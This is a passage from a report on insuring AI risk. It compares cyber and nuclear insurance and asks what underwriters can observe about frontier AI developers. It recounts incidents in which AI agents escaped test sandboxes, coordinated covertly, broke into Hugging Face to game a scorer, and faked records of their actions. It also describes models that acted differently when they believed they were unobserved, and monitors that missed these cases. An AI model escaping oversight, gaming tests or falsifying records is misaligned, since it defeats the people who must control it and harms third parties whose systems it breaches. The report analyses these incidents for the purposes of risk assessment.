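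The insurer collects $8 million and pays out $4 million either way. A careless company that improves its security saves $40,000 a year on its premium if price follows risk, but nothing under the flat price. The loss ratio is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it which kind of pricing insurers use. Trout concedes that his figures provide little evidence of how accurately insurers price individual customers.

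His argument that conditions of cover can work without individual pricing is stronger. Cyber insurers did agree on a few requirements and enforce them across much of the market, which gives the argument some support. But they agreed on multi-factor authentication without good evidence about how well it worked, and Marsh McLennan's data suggest that it does little unless a company applies it thoroughly. Continuous scanning could help insurers find gaps in its use. The cloud companies that host customers' systems could also help, and Trout says they already hold much of the information an insurer needs.

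### Does AI have an equivalent of multi-factor authentication?

Multi-factor authentication is nearly ideal as a condition of coverage. It works in much the same way at a dentist's office and a steel mill, a company can buy it ready-made, and an inspector can test a login by trying to get in with only a password.

For companies that use AI agents, the closest equivalent is probably a fixed limit on what the agent can do. The refund company could set its payment system to reject any refund above $500 unless a person approves it. An inspector could check this by asking the agent for a $501 refund, without knowing how the model works. As with ICS, the limit has to cover every route. If the agent can also issue store credit, or split one refund into ten, the company could truthfully report that it has a limit and still lose millions.

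Trout suggests that insurers could also require protection against prompt injection. Such protection would be harder to verify, because an agent that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one.

An insurer could ask a frontier AI developer to use multi-factor authentication, which would make its models harder to steal. But no similarly simple check would show whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or whether it will behave in use as it did in testing. To judge those risks, an underwriter would need much more evidence about the developer's own practices, and more skill to interpret it.

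However, Trout points out that AI insurers can test a live AI system quite cheaply, so they don't have to wait for years of claims. An underwriter can have someone attack the refund agent a thousand times before offering a policy. Trout also expects AI insurers to have less trouble with intelligent opponents than cyber insurers had, at least as long as AI systems don't scheme against the people who made them. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise note that many AI failures are accidents. Those failures involve no adversary, such as a ransomware gang, who might study the insurer's requirements and look for a way past them.

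AI insurers face much the same commercial pressures as cyber insurers. Cyber insurers tightened their security requirements when they were losing money and customers were struggling to find cover. AI exclusions in ordinary policies could give specialist insurers similar power over companies that need cover. But if AI insurance becomes as competitive as cyber insurance is now, an insurer that requires thorough testing may lose customers to one that only asks them to fill in a form.

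Lawyers have the same reasons to keep quiet about an AI accident as about a data breach. Trout and his critics largely agree on this point, and both welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments, rather than insurers, to collect incident data. They note that the federal rule requiring companies to report cyber incidents was not due to take effect until 2026, and think it could have come twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't expected insurers to gather the data.

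## How has insurance influenced safety in nuclear power?

People who want insurers to oversee frontier developers often point to American nuclear power. Both industries have few companies, and both face accidents that are very unlikely but could cost more than one company can pay. One company's accident also hurts all the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Joseph Rees called his 1996 book about the American industry *Hostages of Each Other*, and Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would put frontier developers in the same position.

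### Who pays for a $10 billion accident?

In the industry's early years, power companies largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers pooled $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. The government promised another $500 million. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the industry has since replaced the government's share for large reactors with its own money.

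The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme (94 working and one closed) fund a second layer of coverage. They owe a retrospective premium, a payment due only after an accident, of up to about $158 million per reactor, and can owe another 5 percent if that looks insufficient. The two layers come to about $16.3 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability there. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has committed only to deciding whether victims need more help.

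The Act also channels liability to the operator. The operator's cover pays even if a contractor or a valve maker caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out whom to blame. Insurers can put all their capacity into one policy per site instead of spreading it over dozens of suppliers.

The table compares the claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island with those from two hypothetical accidents under today's rules. The larger hypothetical accident is about the size of Fukushima, which caused more than $200 billion of damage.

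| Who pays | $71 million | $10 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's liability insurance | $71 million | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners | nothing | $9.5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Each owner's share, per reactor | nothing | $100 million | $166 million |
| Victims, unless Congress steps in | nothing | nothing | $183.7 billion |

The law divides the bill equally among reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the operator that caused the $10 billion accident owes $100 million per reactor, like everyone else. A company with 20 reactors and a perfect safety record owes $2 billion. The second layer therefore does little to punish a careless operator, but it gives the others a strong reason to monitor that operator.

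The second layer is not funded in advance. Under the standard policy in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, insurers must pay out only the premiums they collect, plus a limited contribution of their own. Owners pay in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society, so victims of a very large accident might have to wait for compensation.

Nuclear operators mostly insure one another, and outside insurers bear little of this risk. In 2019 the companies behind the first layer passed 27.1 percent of that layer's risk to an insurer that the operators own. If that share hasn't changed, outside insurers would pay about $365 million of the $10 billion, or less than 4 percent.

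### Three organisations with different jobs

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies (23 in 2019), writes all nuclear liability policies in the United States. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the insurers' adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families.

Nuclear plant operators insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual like the one the New England mill owners founded. These losses can be much larger than the claims from outsiders. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of cover for such losses at every site, and only NEIL sells it. NEIL also has its own loss-prevention engineers, according to AM Best.

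The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to inspect plants, grade them and spread good practice. INPO sells no insurance and relies mostly on peer pressure.

### What does a bad inspection cost?

ANI's inspectors give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Trout doesn't say how large the surcharges are, but even a 50 percent surcharge would cost about $550,000 a year. A large reactor generates about 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day, worth $960,000 at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, so the surcharge would cost about as much as 14 hours of lost output.

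NEIL considers INPO's inspections when it decides whom to insure and at what price. Trout again gives no amounts, but an earlier contract indicates the scale. NEIL charged the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, $1,323,600 for a year of coverage under its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001). A 20 percent discount, for example, would have saved the plant about $265,000. NEIL could also have demanded up to $6,618,000 more, five times the premium. AM Best reported in 2024 that NEIL can now call for ten times a member's yearly premium, though it has never done so.

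Eligibility for insurance matters much more than its price. The NRC requires operators to carry cover that only NEIL sells, and NEIL sells it only to members of INPO. An operator that left INPO would therefore soon violate the NRC's requirement. That threat is a stronger incentive than any discount could be, but it comes mostly from the NRC's rule. NEIL's condition also requires only membership, not a good INPO grade, so it keeps a badly run plant subject to INPO's inspections without forcing the plant to improve.

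### How much credit does insurance deserve?

American plants did improve. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By about 2007, the median plant produced more than 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven. The report credits the industry's own efforts, with INPO's support.

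ANI issued its first policy to a reactor operator in 1958, and Congress added the shared second layer of coverage in 1975, but neither prevented the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. We can't know how many accidents there would have been without them. Safety improved after the accident, but INPO was founded, regulation got tougher and the industry was badly frightened, all at about the same time, so we can't learn much from that improvement about the effect of insurance alone.

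Trout concludes from this history that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers with outside shareholders. ANI's cover predates the Three Mile Island accident, and he says operators formed their first mutual, NEIL, only afterwards, when the industry began to police itself. However, *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* dates the first American nuclear mutual to 1973, six years before the accident. If that's right, operators already owned an insurer when the accident happened, so INPO looks like the more important change.

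Premiums changed little after the two accidents that frightened the industry most. Liability insurance prices rose "only modestly" after Three Mile Island, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, and ANI's premiums didn't change after Fukushima. The NRC, meanwhile, ordered plants to add new safety measures.

Rees describes how INPO, in its most dramatic intervention, brought about the removal of a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC. This didn't involve insurance either. Peer pressure worked here because it was backed by a regulator that could close plants. Rees and Neil Gunningham later argued that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears stricter regulation.

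Operators also had a business reason to run their plants better. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, going from 63 to 91 percent of maximum output adds about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $98 million at $40 per megawatt-hour. That is about 90 times the average liability premium for a single-reactor site. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but good maintenance helps with both.

The best evidence in the insurers' favour comes from John Gudgel's doctoral dissertation, which Trout cites. Gudgel found that ANI's ratings of plants correlated with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private. So ANI's engineers can apparently tell better plants from worse ones, which cyber insurers have struggled to do with their customers. The correlation doesn't show that the ratings made any plant safer. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial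 nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which seems right. Insurance probably deserves a modest share of the credit, mainly for keeping every operator inside INPO and for paying a second set of engineers to inspect the plants.

Peer pressure can also work against safety, because companies that share a reputation have a reason to keep quiet about accidents as well as to prevent them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

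### Trout's case for copying the nuclear model

Trout argues that frontier AI developers face the same two problems as nuclear operators. One is free-riding, since a developer that cuts corners gains an advantage over its rivals while the whole industry shares the damage to its reputation. The other is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group makes a dangerous decision for everyone. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. A shared insurer and inspector could give the other developers a say in that decision.

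Trout also thinks insurers can price this sort of risk. ANI has too few past claims to calculate premiums from, so it relies on its underwriters' judgment. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The leading government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. This is impressive, but premiums also have to cover expenses and the cost of capital. Unless the 1981 study removed those costs completely, it overstated how often insurers expected core damage.

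Even a correct average wouldn't show that the insurers were willing to bear much of the risk. After six decades of experience, private insurers were offering less cover in real terms than when they started. ANI's limit was $60 million in 1957, or $546 million in 2019 dollars, and $450 million in 2019.

Trout would like frontier AI developers to form their own mutual insurer before a disaster forces them to, though he expects this would take a law requiring them to carry insurance. He sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, as a possible start, but says it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

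### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear operator needs a licence from the NRC, which can revoke it, but a frontier AI developer in the United States needs no such licence to train or release a model. An AI version of INPO would therefore have no licensing regulator to report uncooperative members to, and developers could decline to buy a policy from an AI version of NEIL. This is the most serious objection to the comparison, because much of the nuclear system's force comes from the licence. Trout agrees that government has to play a part, so the objection applies mostly to anyone who expects a voluntary scheme to be as effective.

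Nuclear operators also had little reason to keep safety secrets from each other. For much of the industry's history, most power companies had a local monopoly, so a plant in Georgia lost nothing by showing a plant in Illinois how to maintain its pumps. This is less true today because many states have opened electricity generation to competition, but customers still don't choose an electricity supplier for its reactor technology. Frontier AI developers, however, compete for customers with the same models that an inspector would need to examine. They might reasonably refuse to let a rival's engineers inspect them, and agreements between developers on when to release a model could break antitrust law.

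A pool of frontier developers would also have far fewer members. Split among 95 reactors, $9.5 billion comes to $100 million each, but five developers would owe $1.9 billion each. Larger shares would give each developer more reason to watch the others, but one bankruptcy could leave the fund $1.9 billion short.

Newcomers are a problem even for INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that many new reactor companies have joined INPO's programme for suppliers but a number of others haven't. Devanney, a critic who blogs about nuclear power, says that the big plant owners control INPO and have no wish to help new competitors. He also calls it a monopoly obsessed with paperwork and says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium. His tone is hostile, but the conflict of interest is real, and it would be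 stronger in an industry where a newcomer might overtake everyone within a year.

The premise of shared designs fits AI better. American reactors come in two main types, so a fault in one warns the operators of many others. Frontier models also have much in common, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on another's. A shared inspector could pass on such warnings quickly. But a frontier developer's main model probably changes considerably in the year after an inspection, while a reactor, like the lamps that Underwriters Laboratories tested, stays much the same.

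Nuclear inspectors also know roughly what a safe plant looks like. Engineers can trace how a failed valve, a flooded generator and a tired operator could combine to damage a core, and estimate how likely each step is. They can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. Much of this knowledge came from decades of running the same kinds of reactor. Trout admits that the equivalent sciences for AI, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, are only a few years old, and that the developers have nearly all the expertise. He suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear power companies have done. This would help, but the engineers could only check for problems that someone already knows how to detect.

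## What can an underwriter observe about a frontier developer?

A nuclear insurer's engineers can walk around a plant, read its instruments and compare it with dozens of others. An underwriter assessing a frontier developer has mostly documents, nearly all written by the developer. The outside scans that cyber insurers use won't help much. Proeve points out in his article for Insurance Thought Leadership that a public chatbot may reveal something about how well it resists prompt injection, but nothing about what the company's agents have authority to do or what happens after one of them makes a bad decision.

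An underwriter needs evidence that an outsider can check, that stays true for most of a policy year, and that has some connection with losses. Nobody has published a claims record for frontier developers, so the last column of this table is a judgement.

| Evidence | Can an outsider check it? | When does it go out of date? | Does it predict losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and usage | Yes, from accounts and logs | Within months | The scale of losses, roughly |
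| Sector of deployment | Partly, through customers | Within months | How costly a failure would be |
| Security certificates | Yes | Within a year | Some break-ins, on the systems covered |
| System cards | Partly | At the next model | The type of failure more than its severity |
| Outside evaluations | Yes, within the agreed scope | At the next model | Somewhat |
| Incident reports | Only with access to logs | Within weeks, as investigators learn more | Yes, if she knows how hard the company looked |
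| Internal use of models | Only from inside | Within weeks | Probably |
| Training environments | Only from inside | Within weeks | Probably |
| Staffing | Headcount, but not what people do | Within months | Weakly |
| Board oversight | The structure, but not the practice | Slowly | Weakly |

### What developers publish

An underwriter can check revenue and usage most easily. Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, evaluation results and how widely a developer deploys its models. He notes that workers' compensation insurers already base premiums on estimated payroll and correct the bill at the end of the year. An AI insurer could do the same with usage.

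In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never sold and only a few of its staff used. Revenue and customer usage figures would not have included that model.

A security certificate can be accurate and still not cover the relevant risk. OpenAI reports that the break-in did not affect its customer data or products, so a certificate about protecting customer data could have stayed true throughout. Similarly, knowing which sectors use a developer's models helps an underwriter guess what a failure at a hospital or a bank would cost, but much of the risk may arise before the developer has deployed anything.

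Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's cards described two faults in its Claude models. The models sometimes interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing a task, and sometimes took harmful actions to finish one. Both faults later contributed to break-ins at real companies. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal that the faults were this severe. An underwriter who had read the cards carefully would have known about the faults but not their severity.

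System cards also leave out models a developer keeps to itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in a separate risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. These reports are frequent enough for an annual renewal, but too infrequent to show an underwriter what a developer is running today.

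Worse, the same 186-page report revealed a gap in Anthropic's use of classifiers, automatic filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, adds that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. If an insurance form had asked in that period whether the filters were on, Anthropic would presumably have answered yes in good faith.

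Incident reports seem to be the closest thing to a claims record. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But a company's count depends on how hard it searches, and a company that never searched would report none. Anthropic found three break-ins when it scanned about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in a set that the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If an underwriter simply charged more for each reported incident, developers would have a financial reason not to search.

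### What stays inside the company

Some of the most useful evidence concerns how a developer trains its models. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a task has a loophole, a model can learn to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. The company froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, and returned them to use only after fixing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

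Anthropic then tested what such environments do to a model by training one on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed computer environment used for a test) and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. Anthropic was testing its own model, and every attack was simulated. Even so, this is better evidence than an underwriter has for most of the table, because it links a practice she could ask about to behaviour that could produce a claim.

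An underwriter couldn't compare developers by the share of environments they flag, though, because a strict reviewer might flag 10 percent of a set and a lax one only 2 percent of the same set. It would be more useful to request a random sample of environments, which her own expert could try to exploit.

Internal use of models is just as hard to see. Anthropic says that by April its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its usual access controls and monitoring weren't built for. An underwriter wouldn't learn about this kind of use from a developer's customers or revenue.

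Staffing is easier to count but can mislead. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. An underwriter visiting in May would have been impressed with good reason, but Anthropic later admitted that this work had overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where its models were breaking into real systems.

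OpenAI had an internal safety advisory group and a board committee on safety and security. An underwriter can't tell from the existence of either whether bad news reaches senior people. She might learn more by asking for a list of the last 20 serious alerts, with the most senior person who heard about each one.

### Why isn't testing the model enough?

An underwriter could hire experts to test the model directly instead of relying on written accounts of it. But the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

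Anthropic ran into a confusing version of this problem when it built a simulation of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, or they might have called it a simulation too, as Mythos 5 did. An underwriter would want to charge very different premiums in these two cases, but couldn't tell them apart from the 30 percent figure.

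An underwriter can't rely on interviews with the model alone. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when the interviewers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Scores also depend on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 62.5 percent if the tester excludes those 20 tasks. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model can complete half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, and METR did not consider its figures robust.

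The test behind the Hugging Face break-in shows how large the difference can be. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. Together, OpenAI's models have solved 700 of its 898 tasks without cheating, or 78 percent. But OpenAI's agents worked out how the codes were generated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained a code. An agent could have submitted the right code for any task without exploiting anything.

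A model's behavior also depends on the instructions and software it runs with. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the setup that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. An underwriter who tested only the product on sale would have got a reassuring result, quite possibly a correct one for that product, but would have missed the much higher rate in other setups.

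Finally, the developer may replace the model during the policy year. Hunton advises buyers to check whether a policy covers only today's technology or also the more capable systems they could deploy before it expires. Weil would insure the developer instead of a particular model, and would have the insurer reassess the risk after a big change, such as a new frontier training run, the public release of a model's weights, or abilities beyond those already evaluated. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the change. The internal model in the Hugging Face case was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had been trained further in persistence and in working with other agents. A rule based on size or computing power might not have detected that difference.

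### Could an insurer have seen the Hugging Face break-in coming?

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in sandboxes without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. They used it to leave one another notes, and later to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 taking part in the attack. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored in order to trick the scorer.

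According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote the first known stray file to Artifactory |
| 12 May | An agent posted the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory; around then, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access |
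| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over Artifactory, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

A questionnaire in early June could have revealed some of the weaknesses. OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same Artifactory password. It monitored models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work), but focused on internal coding rather than research. OpenAI could have answered questions about both. But if an underwriter had asked whether dangerous tests were sealed off from the internet, the company would probably have said yes and believed it. The right questions are also easy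 to write in hindsight. In June, an underwriter would have needed to ask which services a sandboxed agent could reach, and then recognize a package store as a risk.

An auditor with access to the files could have done better. After 26 May, the agents' messages were stored in Artifactory, and an internal team had already seen some of this activity. The auditor could also have asked whether every task was solvable, since ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might not be. That question turned out to be important, because the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

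The audit would have had to happen at the right time. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a one in eight chance of falling in the 46 days between 26 May and 11 July, and an audit in March would have come before the first known stray file.

Continuous monitoring gave a warning two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. An insurer receiving the same alert would probably have known less about it than the staff did. But it could have required in advance that a test stop until someone could explain the alert. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule, under which its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An auditor could check compliance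 from the timestamps, though the rule will also interrupt a lot of harmless work.

OpenAI says its new chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff also had a warning on 27 June, and it didn't help.

Other weaknesses became visible only later. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so no form or checklist would have listed them. OpenAI also went back through its training records and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the runs that produced the internal model. The records existed before July, but OpenAI didn't yet know what to search them for.

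Even after the event, outsiders found the evidence hard to examine. Three investigators for METR spent six days at OpenAI and went through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, more than a quarter of the $1.5 million that a $50 million policy would bring in at a premium rate of 3 percent. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the record of their actions.

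The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The terms METR and OpenAI agreed on did not cover two subjects an insurer would care about more than almost anything else: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how its staff had investigated the incident.

### A simpler failure at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic began checking its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open without either company knowing. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, dated from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about half a year.

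A questionnaire would have failed here too, because both companies would have unknowingly given the wrong answer. But an auditor could have found the fault in minutes by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox. The auditor would have needed permission to inspect the supplier's systems as well as the developer's, but no special knowledge of AI. Anthropic now wants its testing partners to verify the connection before every evaluation.

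Anthropic replayed the incidents through its new monitors, and the ones that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. An underwriter who gave a discount for monitoring would need to know which kind the developer used.

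Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. After more investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence. An insurer that repriced the policy in August would have based the new premium on the wrong cause.

### Reasons to disclose, and reasons not to

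A developer that gives false answers may lose its cover, as the electronics manufacturer ICS did. Companies try to limit that risk in ways that make their answers less useful. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, gives an example in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* When an insurer writes a company's test records and safety procedures into the policy, he advises the company to make sure that a misstatement counts against it only if it was important and the company knew it was false, and that a misstatement can't cancel the whole policy.

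This seems fair, because without such protection OpenAI could have lost its cover for sincerely describing its sandboxes as isolated. But Halbreich also observes that a risk manager can more easily confirm what policies a company has than whether people follow them, and suggests limiting the statement to what the manager personally knows. The underwriter then learns reliably what the policies are, but whether people follow them matters more. On 27 June, for instance, she would have wanted to know what the person on call did.

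Candid records can also be used against a company in court. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, Hugging Face's lawyers would surely want the record of the decision to let the test continue. A company that expects this may write less down. CrowdStrike and other experts were retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers in the investigation, the same arrangement that made data breaches so hard for cyber insurers to learn from. OpenAI still published a detailed account, which many breached companies don't.

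Publishing also exposes a developer to political criticism. After Anthropic answered questions from Congress about its incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar replied that nothing in the response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is reasonable, but a developer that had kept quiet would not have received the letter. METR's investigators felt a similar pressure. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

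Insurers, too, sometimes prefer not to know about a client's weaknesses. Proeve recalls learning at a cyber insurance agency that a client could sue the agency if it scanned the client's network, found a weakness and did nothing.

Developers also face some pressure to disclose risks. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for leaving important risks out of its prospectus. According to Hunton, Anthropic's prospectus discloses that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". An insurer could further encourage disclosure by promising that a promptly reported near miss won't raise the next premium or count against a claim. Weil would also have insurers charge more wherever the risk is unclear, so that a developer could lower its premium by being easier to inspect. Insurers would need both measures, because a surcharge for secrecy won't produce much candour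 if the developer expects a bigger surcharge for what it reveals.

### Would insurers see the new audits?

Lawmakers and developers are creating other ways for outsiders to see inside these companies. The furthest-reaching federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Weil, it would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. He doesn't list insurers among the recipients of these reports. Developers would typically choose and pay the auditors, which would create the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings.

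Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers starting in 2028, too late to help underwriters with policies written now. Connecticut has created a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

California's SB 813 offered developers more protection by shielding them from lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had been signed, so an underwriter should check its status and final wording. A strong shield could work against insurers, because a developer with less liability has less to insure and less reason to give an underwriter information. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have auditors enrol with the state.

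The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so an insurer couldn't count on the audit taking place or on seeing the results.

Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer, could be more useful because they don't have to wait for a yearly visit. Anthropic committed to having them in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator in the building on 27 June could have asked why the test was still running. Their usefulness depends heavily on the terms of their access. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and seven agreed questions. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR an extendable eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

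Under any of these arrangements, an insurer will probably see the full results only if the developer shares them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, and an underwriter would want some of that information. The underwriter could require a confidential copy of the unedited findings as a condition of cover. The developer might refuse, and its staff might talk less freely to an evaluator whose findings go to the company that decides whether to pay the developer's claims.

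## Are insurance savings large enough to influence a well-funded developer?

A developer that won't show an underwriter its confidential records may have to pay more for insurance or go without it. That is a serious threat to a company that needs the policy, but frontier developers hold little coverage compared with the claims they could face, and the richest could pay very large claims themselves.

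### What cover do frontier developers hold?

OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI may have bought more since. It was also considering self-insurance, which means setting money aside for losses instead of paying an insurer to cover them. The money would have come from roughly $60 billion of investors' funds, 200 times the size of the cover.

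Insurance didn't fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the company paid part of it with its own money, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates one instalment of $450 million to August 2026, with the next due by September 2027 or soon after a large enough fundraising. The settlement was a heavy burden when Anthropic agreed to it, equal to about a third of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, a Wall Street Journal figure quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1.5 billion every eight days.

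Anthropic's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), published on 26 October, warns that a catastrophic AI incident would be too large for any single insurer, and possibly for the whole industry, to cover. National Law Review quotes it as also warning that Anthropic may be unable to get some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, as saying that long lists are common. The warnings therefore don't prove that any insurer turned Anthropic down, but they match what brokers and insurers say about the market.

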